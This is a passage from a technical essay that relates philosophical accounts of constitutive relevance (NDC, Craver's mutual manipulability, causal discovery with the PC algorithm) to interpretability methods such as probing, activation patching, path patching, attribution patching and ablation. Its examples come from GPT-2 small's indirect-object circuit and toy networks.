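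S is in none of the sets in the first three rows but appears in the last, so a researcher who had stopped one step earlier would have excluded it. This illustrates Baumgartner and Casini's claim that a single experiment can refute a proposed set, but no finite number can prove that a particular part is not a constituent. Proving that a part is a constituent is no easier, because the fourth condition covers every cause one might ever add. They compare constitution in this respect to causal irrelevance, which one can support only by failing to find an effect.

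### NDC and standing conditions

The last row contradicts Baumgartner and Casini, who proposed NDC. They say that if a bicycle's bottom bracket is a standing condition, NDC does not count it as a constituent of the bicycle's movement, because the bracket and the movement share no common causes. But in the same paper they write that dust, moisture and rust can alter the bracket, and that the bracket influences the movement, so rust in the bracket is a cause of changes in both.

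They could answer that the rust changes the bracket and the bracket changes the movement, which is a chain rather than a common cause. But then the bracket, a part of the moving bicycle, would cause the bicycle's motion, and NDC starts from the assumption that parts do not cause their wholes. The ruling makes sense if the phenomenon is only the output of pedalling, the bicycle's forward motion. But the spindle is then also a cause of the phenomenon rather than a part of it, and under NDC the phenomenon would have no constituents at all.

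The ruling holds for the network only if nothing can change S. No input changes S, so a researcher who varied only the input would correctly report that S and ψ have no common cause. But the program can overwrite S, so ψ has a cause that affects S and neither A nor B, and the fourth condition requires us to include that cause. We could save the ruling by admitting only changes to the input, but then NDC could not distinguish C from A. NDC therefore agrees with the regularity theory on all four components. Neither gives us a reason to list S separately as a standing condition. To justify that, we have to record that S does not respond to the input.

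### Components that feed into one another

The four-part network is an easy case for NDC because none of its components affects another. Heads in a transformer do affect one another, which makes Minimality a serious problem. Suppose component D passes its value to component E, and only E delivers the output. Anything that changes the output through D also changes E, but overwriting E changes the output without changing D. The set {E} therefore satisfies Coupling by itself, {D} does not, and {D, E} is not minimal. As a result, D is not a constituent under NDC, although the output always depends on it.

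In GPT-2 small, the last MLP layer reads a residual stream to which all 144 attention heads have contributed. Nearly any earlier change that alters the logits will also alter what this layer computes, at least slightly, and overwriting the layer can alter the logits without altering any head. A set containing only this layer would then satisfy Coupling, and NDC would exclude every attention head in the model. Baumgartner and Casini's own example seems to have the same problem. They count the engine, the transmission and the wheels as constituents of the car's cruising, but it's hard to think of a change to the engine that alters the cruising and leaves the wheels turning as before.

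A natural repair is to ask which component each cause changes *directly*. Overwriting D then counts as a change to D and not to E, so both belong to the set. But so does every other component that can affect the behaviour, which in a transformer is nearly all of them, because each can be overwritten without directly changing anything else in the model. NDC would then have the same flaw as the view that a component belongs to a circuit whenever a path from the input to the output runs through it.

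Like the fat-handedness criterion, the theory is more useful for showing that a list of components is incomplete. If overwriting the last MLP layer changes the logit difference on some sentence, it breaks the coupling between the behaviour and Wang and colleagues' 26 heads, because it changes the behaviour without changing any of the heads.

Woodward has objected to NDC's use of the term "common cause". In his view, two effects have a common cause only if one could set each of them independently, and nobody can do this with a whole and its constituents. Baumgartner and Casini reply that the label doesn't matter and that anyone who dislikes it may say "two-path cause" instead. A more important question is whether scientists reason as NDC describes. In 2017 Baumgartner and Casini admitted that they had not tried to reconstruct any real research in terms of NDC. In 2025 they cited two later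 papers, one by van Eck and one by Serban and Holm, which argue that NDC fits scientific practice better than Craver's test does.

### Finding constituents with a causal-discovery algorithm

Statisticians and computer scientists have developed algorithms that infer a causal graph from data, and Gebharter (2017), in *Uncovering constitutive relevance relations in mechanisms*, investigates whether one of them could find constituents too. These algorithms work with Bayesian networks, which are graphs of arrows between variables combined with probabilities. The graph must satisfy the Markov condition, which allows one to calculate the probability of any combination of values from each variable's probability given its parents, the variables with arrows into it. For the four-part network this is

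P(x, A, B, C, S, Y) = P(x) × P(A | x) × P(B | x) × P(C | x) × P(S) × P(Y | A, B, S)

Gebharter argues that constitutive relations produce the same kind of factorisation as causal ones. If so, a causal discovery algorithm should find both kinds of relation.

He chose the PC algorithm, which begins by linking every pair of variables. It then removes the link between two variables if they are statistically independent, either outright or given the values of some of the variables still linked to them. Finally, it turns links into arrows where the pattern of independence allows. For instance, if A and B are each linked to Y but not to each other, and A and B were independent without our knowing Y, then both arrows point to Y.

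We can run PC by hand on A, B, C, S and Y. In ordinary runs S never varies, so PC removes all its links immediately. A, B, C and Y always have the same value. Once we know B, learning A tells us nothing more about Y, so PC removes the link between A and Y even though A is one of Y's causes. It removes other links in the same way until only one is left, with no other linked variable to condition on. If PC takes the pairs in alphabetical order, that last link is between Y and C, the one component that has no causal connection to Y.

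The result is much better if a program sets A, B, C and S on every run by tossing a separate fair coin for each:

| Component | P(Y = 1) when it is 1 | P(Y = 1) when it is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| C | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| S | 3/4 | 0 |

C is independent of Y, so PC removes the link between them. It keeps the links between Y and each of A, B and S, because conditioning on other components never makes them independent of Y, and it correctly directs all three links toward Y. Like the regularity theory, the algorithm needs interventions to get the right answer for this network.

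But these arrows represent causal relations, and the aim was to find constitutive ones. Suppose we add the phenomenon ψ to the variables. Since ψ and Y always have the same value, A is independent of ψ given Y, and of Y given ψ. PC therefore removes A's links to both. It removes B's and S's links for the same reason, which leaves no component linked to the phenomenon.

PC fails here because it assumes that the only independences in the data are those the graph's structure implies, and variables that fix one another's values violate this assumption. Casini and Baumgartner (2023), in *The PC Algorithm and the Inference to Constitution*, argue that mechanistic systems violate PC's assumptions widely, and they question Gebharter's treatment of constitution as a deterministic form of direct causation. Glymour, Ramsey and Wang (2023), in *How PC Can Discover "Constitution"*, defend the algorithm,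 which Glymour helped to invent. They give conditions under which it finds constitution from the kind of data Gebharter describes, and report that scientists in two fields have already used it for this purpose with data arranged differently. They also argue that it is more reliable than the standard methods when no experiments are available.

Even if they are right, an arrow in PC's graph does not show whether it stands for causation or constitution. Telling them apart requires information about which variables are parts of which, and *The PC Algorithm and the Inference to Constitution* notes that every proposed solution to the problem takes this information for granted. A researcher studying a neural network gets it from the program, along with the causal graph that PC was designed to recover. Such an algorithm would be most helpful where the program does not specify the parts, for example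 in grouping thousands of neurons into larger components before testing any of them.

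## Changing the input and recording the component

The least compute-intensive experiment on a network is to change its input and record what its components do. Two forward passes are enough to record every component, whereas overwriting components takes a separate run for each. This is CR2*'s version of the top-down experiment, in which the researcher changes the input rather than the behaviour as a whole.

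### Choosing a pair of inputs

The procedure has four steps:

1. Write two inputs, x and x′, that differ only in what drives the behaviour. Keep them the same length, so that each token in one has a counterpart in the other.
2. Run the network on both and check that its output changes.
3. Save the value of each component c in both runs and calculate the difference, c(x′) − c(x). If the value is a vector, the length of the difference measures how much it changed.
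4. Repeat this with many pairs, including control pairs whose difference should not matter, such as a sentence set in a store and the same sentence set in a park.

The controls are necessary because almost any edit to the input slightly changes the outputs of most of a transformer's components. If a head's output changes as much when "store" becomes "park" as when one name replaces another, the head is not responding to names in particular.

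An experimenter can easily get the second step wrong by checking only that the *correct* answer changes. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used 197 pairs of pictures in which an edit changed the correct count, for example by giving an ostrich a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about pictures, was right about 138 of the unedited pictures, but for 131 of those it gave the same answer after the edit. Zhou and colleagues wanted to study this failure, but such pairs would be of little use to someone looking for a circuit that counts legs, because the edit rarely changes the model's answer.

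The choice of pair also determines which components look like standing conditions. In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", changing the second "John" to "Alice" removes the repetition. Heads in GPT-2 small attend only to their own position and earlier ones, so every component at a position before the changed word has exactly the same value in both runs. This includes the Previous Token Heads, which act just after the first "John". For this pair they look like standing conditions, although Wang and colleagues list them in the circuit. Changing the *first* "John" to "Alice" also removes the repetition, but then the Previous Token Heads receive a different name and their outputs can change.

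In the four-part network, Y = S × max(A, B), suppose S copies a second input, s, instead of staying at 1. Changing x from 0 to 1 while s is 1 changes A, B and C but not S. If s goes from 0 to 1 while x is 1, S changes and the other three parts stay the same. The output goes from 0 to 1 in both cases. Whether S is a standing condition therefore depends on whether we want to explain how the output responds to x or to s. Researchers should publish their input pairs along with their list of components, and use several kinds of pair if the behaviour depends on several features of the input.

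### Mechanistically mediated effects

Suppose the recordings show that the Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary" more strongly when "John" is repeated. We might say that they do so because the model is performing the task, as if the whole acted on its parts. Craver and Bechtel (2007) argue in *Top-down causation without top-down causes* that such statements are acceptable as shorthand for ordinary causation between things at the same level combined with constitution, which connects the levels. They call this combination a mechanistically mediated effect.

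In one of their examples, a man called Hal starts a game of tennis, and his muscle cells begin to use more glucose. The game's apparent downward effect on the cells comes from a chain of ordinary causes that starts with nerve signals reaching the muscles. These signals make the muscles contract, which turns ATP, the molecule that supplies the cell's energy, into ADP. The extra ADP allows the reactions that break down glucose to go ahead. The only relation between levels is that the nerve signals are part of playing tennis.

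The statement about the heads can be analysed in the same way. Performing the task consists partly of the S-Inhibition Heads writing their signal, and this signal causes the Name Mover Heads to attend to "Mary". The recordings are therefore evidence that a difference in the prompt caused a difference in the heads. In *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, Piccinini similarly reads top-down experiments as changes to a whole's input that then affect its parts. Krickel's proposal to treat earlier stages of a behaviour as causes of its components also fits this reading.

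### Leuridan's two-way causation

Leuridan draws the opposite conclusion from the same experiments. He accepts that when a part passes Craver's test, the part and the whole cause each other. As Krickel describes his view, this makes constitutive relevance a special kind of causal relevance. The view is attractive because it treats the experiments as what they appear to be. Craver and Bechtel themselves admit that experiments between levels look much like experiments on causes at a single level.

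Craver and Bechtel reply that a part is not distinct enough from its whole to be its cause. They borrow an example from the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who found a mistake in the *Betty Crocker Cookbook*. The book correctly explains that a microwave oven speeds up the molecules in food, but adds that the molecules then rub together and produce heat by friction. The heat *is* the motion of the molecules, so the motion doesn't have to produce it. Craver and Bechtel think that people who believe in causation between levels often make the same mistake.

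Timing creates another difficulty. In Leuridan's loops, the state of a part and the state of the whole would have to cause each other at the same moment, so neither could come about until the other had. Ordinary feedback, such as that between a thermostat and a room's temperature, avoids this problem because, as Krickel points out, it links different events at different times.

Craver and Bechtel concede that none of their arguments is decisive, and someone willing to revise the concept of causation could resist them all. Leuridan's argument is more vulnerable in its premise that experimenters intervene ideally on wholes, because a researcher who edits a prompt does not. The edit changes some tokens, the tokens affect the early layers, and the early layers affect the head. A forward pass contains no loops, so no step in the program corresponds to the supposed influence of the whole computation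 on the head. When a model writes several words in a row, each word becomes part of the next input, but this is ordinary feedback over time. A researcher can explain the recordings without two-way causation and use them without settling the philosophical dispute.

### Components that are carried along

The more serious limitation is that the experiment doesn't test the component's effects. In the four-part network, C matches A and B on every input, so recording can't distinguish it from them.

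Craver and Bechtel describe a similar case, in which Ignatius pushes a cart full of hot dogs to the street corner. The hot dogs are only "carried along for the ride". Hal's muscle cells are also carried along when he swings his racket, but they help to swing it. Someone who recorded only positions would see both the hot dogs and the muscle cells move with the whole.

Recording where a head attends does not reliably show which positions affect the output. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compares attention with causal effect in a transformer trained on a problem in number theory. The positions for the primes 11 and 13 received the most attention. But when the researchers replaced activations one position at a time, the position for 31 had the largest effect, although it received almost no attention, and the position for 11 was not among the top ten.

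### Information that is present but unused

A researcher might hope to do better by checking *what* a component carries. If a probe can read the model's answer, or something needed for it, from a component, it seems unlikely that the component is merely carried along. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this inference on BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from their context. Their method removes a property from the activations and measures how much the predictions suffer. They train a linear probe with weights W to read the property from the activations h, then apply a projection P that deletes the directions the probe uses, so that

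W P h = 0

They train a new probe on what remains and repeat the process until no probe scores more than one percentage point above always guessing the most common label.

Probes predicted with 85.1% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59.3% for guessing. Removing this information barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing detailed part-of-speech information reduced accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 56.5%. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage caused by removal.

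The result for phrase boundaries is harder to interpret than it looks, because BERT's input in these tests included the word it was predicting. When the word was masked, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases begin reduced accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end reduced it to 56.2%. Elazar and colleagues also changed only the representations used for the final prediction, and they suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

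Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a closer match to C. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count up to ten shapes in an image, and it made no errors. The model represents each patch of the image as a token and takes its answer from an extra token called CLS. Huang and Chang made pairs of images that differed by one or more shapes. They copied a token's activation from one run into the other, one layer at a time, and checked whether the predicted count changed. They also trained probes to read the count from the same kinds of token.

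| Token | Can a probe read the count? | Does copying the token change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, middle layers | only weakly | yes |
| Shape, final layers | yes, above 90% | no |
| CLS, middle layers | yes, about 90% | no |
| CLS, final layers | yes | yes |

In the final layers, a shape's token contains the count but does not influence the answer. This must be true at the last layer, where the token is exactly like C, because no attention step remains to carry information from it to CLS. The opposite happens in the middle layers, where shape tokens affect the answer but a researcher who chose components by probe accuracy would have missed them.

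The CLS token in the middle layers is harder to interpret. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing new information from the shapes into it. If so, copying CLS alone may fail because the other tokens supply the original count again, just as setting A to 0 fails to change Y while B is 1. The information in CLS could then be redundant rather than unused. The same doubt applies to the ostrich pictures, where Zhou and colleagues could often read the correct count from the middle layers at the last token of the question, but copying that token's state there had little effect on the answer.

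Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a model doesn't use some information because they never removed it. They often delete only the one direction that a probe found. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives the example of an activation that stores a value y twice, h = (y, y). Deleting the first coordinate leaves (0, y), which disables the original probe, but a new probe can read y from the second coordinate. In every case Jiang checked, a new probe recovered the original accuracy. Erasing all the directions that a linear probe could use, as Elazar and colleagues did, lowered the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 0.71 and 0.89, while erasing equally many random directions lowered it by less than 0.03. Anyone who claims that a model doesn't use some information should therefore train a new probe after the deletion.

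Some of the best evidence comes from studies that don't delete components. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, examined the Pythia language models at eight points in their training. After 1,000 steps, a probe could read the answers to simple tasks with a score of at least 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. But the largest model's own answers started at 0.52 and passed 0.9 only at the last point. A model that answers at chance can hardly be basing its answers on the information the probe reads.

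### Excluding a component without touching it

A recorded change shows that the input influences the component on the pairs tested. This makes the component a candidate for the circuit, but the researcher still has to find out whether the component influences the output.

The *absence* of a change can prove more. If a component has exactly the same value in both runs, then c(x′) = c(x), and its indirect effect is

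Y(x, c(x′)) − Y(x, c(x)) = 0

If a component's activation is the same on both inputs of a pair, none of the difference in output passed through that component. This rules it out as a carrier of influence for that pair without overwriting it, although it may still be a standing condition. The activations have to match exactly, since later layers could amplify a small change. In a model like GPT-2 small, they match exactly for every component at a position before the first edited token, so a pair that differs only late in the sentence rules out a large part of the graph. For components at later positions, the conclusion holds only for the intact network, because a backup head that stays the same in normal runs may begin to respond once other heads are disabled.

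## Changing the component and recording the output

One cannot tell C from A from recordings, so one has to change a component to find out whether it influences the output. The crudest way is to damage it. Millière and Buckner recount that early connectionist researchers disabled nodes at random and found that networks, like brains, tend to get worse gradually instead of failing all at once. Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces a component's activation with that component's activation on another input.

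The other input determines what information patching changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The activations carry information about the landmark and the language of the sentence. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while activations from an Italian translation would change the language.

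### Activation patching step by step

The procedure takes a normal input, an altered input and a measure m of the output, such as the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".

1. Run the model on the normal input. Save the activations and the measure, m(normal).
2. Run it on the altered input. Save the activations and the measure, m(altered).
3. Run it again on one of the two inputs, but overwrite one component with its saved activation from the other. Let all later components recalculate, and record m(patched).
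4. Divide the change that the patch caused by the difference between the two unpatched runs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every component, and average over many pairs of inputs.

Step 3 has two versions. In noising, the researcher runs the normal input and inserts an altered activation. In denoising, the researcher runs the altered input and inserts a normal activation. The normalised effects are

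Noising effect = (m(normal) − m(patched)) / (m(normal) − m(altered))

Denoising effect = (m(patched) − m(altered)) / (m(normal) − m(altered))

Zhang and Nanda (2023) use the second formula in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. In both formulas, 0 means that the patch made no difference and 1 means that it had the same effect as changing the whole input. A component that works against the right answer gets a negative score. Apart from sign, the numerators are Pearl's two indirect effects, one for each direction of change.

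A patch can also produce a score above zero just by damaging the model. If the altered sentence swaps the roles of "Mary" and "John", GPT-2 small's logit difference, "Mary" minus "John", is about 3.56 on the normal sentence and −3.56 on the altered one. A patch that left the model unable to tell the names apart would bring the difference to 0 on either sentence, and both formulas would give 3.56 / 7.12 = 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise researchers to look at each answer's logit separately as well.

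### Noising and denoising

Noising tests whether the component is necessary for the output when everything else is normal. It corresponds to CR1i, the inhibition experiment in Craver and colleagues' matched interlevel experiments. Denoising tests whether restoring the component is enough to restore the output. It comes close to CR1e, the excitation experiment, but the altered prompt usually has a different answer, which the restored component has to override. This is more like stimulating a worm's neuron while someone touches its tail than stimulating it while the worm is at rest. Both procedures largely satisfy the Matching condition, because the component actually has the inserted activation on one of the two inputs.

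In the four-part network, let the normal input be x = 1 and the altered input x = 0. The denominator is then 1, so A's scores are the sizes of the two indirect effects calculated earlier, 0 for noising and 1 for denoising. If we replace the OR with an AND, so that Y = S × min(A, B), the results are reversed:

Noising: Y = 1 × min(0, 1) = 0, so the effect is 1 − 0 = 1

Denoising: Y = 1 × min(1, 0) = 0, so the effect is 0 − 0 = 0

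| Component | OR, noising | OR, denoising | AND, noising | AND, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher would miss A and B in the first network by only noising, and in the second by only denoising. S, like any standing condition, scores 0 throughout because its value is the same in both runs.

Researchers often describe noising as a test of necessity and denoising as a test of sufficiency. These labels are correct only relative to the state of the other components. In the OR network, A is sufficient for the output when B is off but unnecessary when B is on. Heimersheim and Nanda add that the two procedures usually aren't complements, and that a positive result from one does not imply a positive result from the other.

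Their toy example shows another difference. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one attention head and one neuron. The head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and the neuron combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". The altered input is random words. Noising identifies both the head and the neuron. Denoising the head doesn't restore the output, because the word "Peace" is still missing. Denoising the neuron does, because its saved activation already reflects the head's output. A late component can therefore restore the output by itself even though the model normally needs several earlier ones to compute it.

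For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda say that successful denoising identifies a cross-section of the circuit, a set of components through which all the relevant information passes. Zhang and Nanda found one in GPT-2 small. Restoring the values of the S-Inhibition Heads in altered sentences brought the normalised logit difference to 1.04, which is full recovery. The Name Mover Heads were still necessary, but they didn't need to be patched because they received the right signal.

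Even a component that scores 0 in both directions may belong to the circuit. Consider a network with two pairs of components, all of which copy x:

Y = max(min(A, B), min(D, E))

Noising A leaves Y at max(min(0, 1), min(1, 1)) = 1, since D and E are still on. Denoising A leaves Y at max(min(1, 0), min(0, 0)) = 0, since B is still off. Patching A alone has no effect either way, but denoising A and B together raises the output to 1. Finding such components requires patching them in groups.

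### Path patching

Patching a component shows that it affects the output but not by which route. In these two networks, D influences the output by different routes:

Network 1: D = x, E = D, Y = 2E

Network 2: D = x, E = D, Y = D + E

In both networks, the output is 2 when x is 1 and 0 when x is 0, and noising D lowers it from 2 to 0. Changing only the value that Y receives from D, while holding E at 1, distinguishes them. The output of network 1 stays at 2 because D acts entirely through E. The output of network 2 falls to 0 + 1 = 1, so half of D's effect is direct.

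This is path patching, which tests a connection between a sender and a receiver instead of a whole component. Wang and colleagues developed a version for attention heads:

1. Run the model on the normal and altered inputs and save the activations.
2. Run the normal input with the sender at its altered value and every other head fixed at its normal value. Save what the receiver would now get as input.
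3. Run the normal input again, give the receiver that saved input, and let everything after it recalculate.
4. Compare the logit difference with that of the unpatched model.

Fixing the other heads blocks every route from the sender to the receiver that passes through any of them. The MLP layers are still recomputed, so a "direct" connection in this method may pass through several of them. This suits a study of heads, but an edge in the published circuit can include computation that nobody has examined.

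The receiver can be the final residual stream or another head's queries, keys or values. If it is the final residual stream, the test measures a head's direct effect on the logits. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect the queries of those heads, and so on.

### Testing a Name Mover Head

Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, in layer 9 counting from zero, is one of the three Name Mover Heads. Wang and colleagues noised the direct path from each head to the logits, using altered sentences with three unrelated names. Patching 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 caused large drops in the logit difference, while patching the Negative Name Mover Heads, 10.7 and 11.10, caused large increases.

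A direct effect does not show what a head does, so Wang and colleagues also tested whether these heads copy names. They calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. For all three Name Mover Heads, that name was among the five tokens with the highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

They then removed 9.9 from the circuit by setting its activation to its average, as they had already done for everything outside the circuit. The logit difference fell from 2.62 to 2.26, or 14%. These figures don't fit well with the rest of the paper, which reports a gap of 0.46 between the model and the circuit. That gap implies 3.56 − 0.46 = 3.10 for the intact circuit, not 2.62. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, though its direction is clear.

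Knocking out all three Name Mover Heads lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because later heads made up for most of the loss. The Backup Name Mover Heads accounted for only part of this compensation. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that the Negative Name Mover Heads also suppress the correct name less when the Name Mover Heads stop writing it. Path patching to the logits avoids this compensation because it fixes the later heads at their normal values.

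Zhang and Nanda tested the same heads by denoising. They averaged over 500 sentences and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. In one experiment, they changed the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Restoring head 9.9's normal output met this threshold for the logit difference, but restoring the output of 9.6 or 10.0 did not. In another experiment, they kept the second "John" and replaced the first two names with random ones. They detected all three Name Mover Heads and both Negative Name Mover Heads, but no S-Inhibition Heads.

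They explain the difference by noting that altering the second "John" changes which name is repeated, whereas altering the first two names changes the names the Name Mover Heads copy. The cut-off may also have contributed. In the first experiment, three S-Inhibition Heads had large effects, which raised the standard deviation and made it harder for weaker heads to qualify.

The choice of measure also affected which heads Zhang and Nanda found. With the second "John" altered, the model gave "Mary" an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that probability by more than 0.03. Patching head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, less than the 0.027 drop needed to reach the cut-off. They therefore missed this head when they measured probability, but found it when they measured the logit difference.

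Head 9.9 passes both the noising and the denoising test, so the evidence that it belongs to the circuit is stronger than for 9.6 or 10.0, which Zhang and Nanda detected with only one of the two alterations. But the sizes of its noising and denoising effects are not comparable across the two papers, because the altered sentences differed and Wang and colleagues patched only the direct path.

### Attribution patching

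Patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in both directions takes 2 + 2 × 144 = 290 forward passes per pair of inputs. Exact patching of edges takes far more, because each edge needs its own forward pass. *Beyond Patching* (2026) puts the number of edges between the model's heads, MLP layers and residual stream on the order of 10⁴.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. It uses the gradient, a list of numbers that describes how quickly the measure would change if one nudged each number in an activation. If a component's activation is a in the normal run and a′ in the altered run, then

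m(patched) − m(normal) ≈ (a′ − a) · (gradient of m with respect to a)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the whole calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which produces the gradients. Edge attribution patching applies the same formula to the value one component receives from another. To find circuits, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) ranks the edges by the size of their estimated effects and keeps the top k.

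The estimate assumes that the measure changes at a constant rate from a to a′. Suppose m = min(1, 2a) and the activation falls from 1 to 0. The true effect is −1, but the measure is flat at a = 1, so the gradient and the estimate are both 0. With some measures, the estimate is 0 for every edge. One example is the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. It is at its minimum of 0 before any patch, so its gradient there is 0.

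Integrated gradients reduce the error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two runs. In the example, the gradient is 0 for half the way and 2 for the other half, so the average is 1 and the estimate is (0 − 1) × 1 = −1, which is correct.

They also behave differently from exact patching when either of two components, A or B, is enough to produce the output. The formula A + B − AB matches OR on zeros and ones, and its gradient with respect to A is 1 − B. In the normal run, B is 1 and the gradient is 0, which correctly predicts that noising A has no effect. In the altered run, B is 0 and the gradient is 1, which correctly predicts that denoising A has the full effect. If the input instead moves gradually from 1 to 0, A and B fall together and the gradient rises from 0 to 1, averaging 1/2. A and B then each get a score of size 1/2, although noising either one exactly would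 give 0. AND, with the formula AB, gives scores of the same size.

### Comparing the methods

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared these methods on four models and several tasks. The scores below measure how far the behaviour of the circuits found by each method departs from that of the full model over a range of circuit sizes, so 0 is best. The last column is the average of the published scores for 11 combinations of model and task.

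| Method | Indirect object task, GPT-2 small | Indirect object task, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run on all |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| The same, integrated over inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| The same, integrated over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
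| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Integrating over inputs did best on average, though its lead over plain edge attribution patching was small. It took about five times as much compute, because Mueller and colleagues used five steps. Integrating over activations takes even more, because the number of passes also grows with the number of layers. Patching whole components did much worse, partly because the benchmark counts a component as including all its outgoing edges, which makes these circuits large.

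Exact edge patching was best on GPT-2 small but, surprisingly, poor on Qwen-2.5, even though the other methods were designed to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model with a known circuit for the task and measured how often each method ranked a real edge above a false one. Exact patching scored 0.28, worse than the 0.44 for random scores, while integrating over activations scored 0.81. They suggest that exact patching did poorly because it takes so much compute that they had to use fewer examples, and because it measures each edge alone and so may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

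The OR calculation illustrates the second explanation. An edge with a backup has a noising effect of 0 even when measured exactly, whereas integrating over inputs gives it some credit. Mueller and colleagues did not test whether this explains the difference, but it is a reason not to treat exact noising as the standard for other methods.

Published work often patches in only one direction. Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by noising, Zhang and Nanda only denoised, and Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect by replacing an activation with its value on a counterfactual input, which is noising. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the models that score a language model's answers during training, supports both, with noising as the default. A researcher who leaves a head out of a circuit because noising it had no effect should at least denoise it too, on the same pairs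 of inputs and with the same measure. For edges, exact patching takes too much compute, but a backward pass on the altered input estimates the denoising effect with little extra compute.

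## Choosing the value that replaces a component's activity

A researcher who removes a component from a network has to replace its activity with another value, because later components still need an input in its place. The choice of value can affect whether the component appears to be part of the circuit.

### Four ways to ablate a component

Let A(x) be a component's normal activation on input x, and let Y(x, a) be the output when a researcher sets that activation to a. The four main replacements are:

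- Zero ablation: a = 0.
- Mean ablation: a = the average of A(X) over the task's inputs.
- Resample ablation: a = A(X′), where X′ is another input, drawn at random.
- Optimal ablation: a = a*, the constant that minimises the average of L(Y(X, a), Y(X)).

Li and Janson (2024) proposed optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. It replaces the component's activity with the value a* that minimizes L, a loss measuring how far the ablated output is from the normal one. They search for a* by gradient descent, starting from the mean. Noising takes the replacement value from a matched input instead of a random one. Li and Janson call this counterfactual ablation, but many researchers also call it resample ablation.

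Suppose that in the four-part network, Y = S × max(A, B), the input x is 0 and 1 equally often and is currently 1. A, B and C each have a mean of 1/2, and S has a mean of 1. With squared error as the loss, the best constant for A is 0, because B still produces the right output on both inputs. The best constant for S is 1. If we ablate A and B together, the output is some constant c, and the average loss, ½(1 − c)² + ½c², is smallest at c = 1/2.

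| Ablated component | Y, zero | Y, mean | Y, resample | Y, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B together | 0 | 1/2 | 0 or 1 | 1/2 |

Only zero ablation detects S. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, explains why by splitting a head's output into a reference mean and the variation around it:

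A(x) = μ + δ(x)

A component's activity on an input x is the sum of its mean activity and its deviation from that mean, δ(x). Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). A standing condition has the same activity on every input, so its δ(x) is always 0 and mean ablation doesn't change it. Whether standing conditions count as members of the circuit therefore depends on the replacement value.

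The choice of replacement value has already caused confusion about a circuit that researchers knew in advance. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examined a tiny transformer compiled from a program that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One of its attention heads takes only the characters' positions from the input, and these are the same for every text. Zeroing that connection destroys the position information, but resampling it changes nothing. Arthur Conmy and colleagues had counted the connection as part of the true circuit when they tested three search algorithms that relied on resampling, so all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues stopped counting such connections as part of the circuit, and had all three algorithms test edges, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

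Zero ablation is also unreliable for standing conditions, because its result depends on how the network encodes them. Suppose we rewrite the four-part network so that S = 0 and Y = (1 + S) × max(A, B). The output is the same as before, but zeroing S now changes nothing. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value because there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for a component, although the paper's main experiments use zero ablation.

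*Thinking Sparks!* defends zero ablation on the grounds that it tests complete removal. The versions of mean ablation its researchers tried often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The researchers treat a large effect from zeroing a head only as evidence that the model needs the head, not as an estimate of what the head normally contributes. This restriction is sensible because zeroing a head may also do damage unrelated to its function.

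### What the new value adds

Now let x be 0. Zeroing A leaves the output at 0, the correct value. Mean ablation raises it to max(1/2, 0) = 1/2, and resampling raises it to 1 in half of cases. B already had all the information that A lost, so the change in output must come from the new value, which gives the rest of the network misleading information about the input. Li and Janson call this "spoofing", and they call the loss of the original information "deletion".

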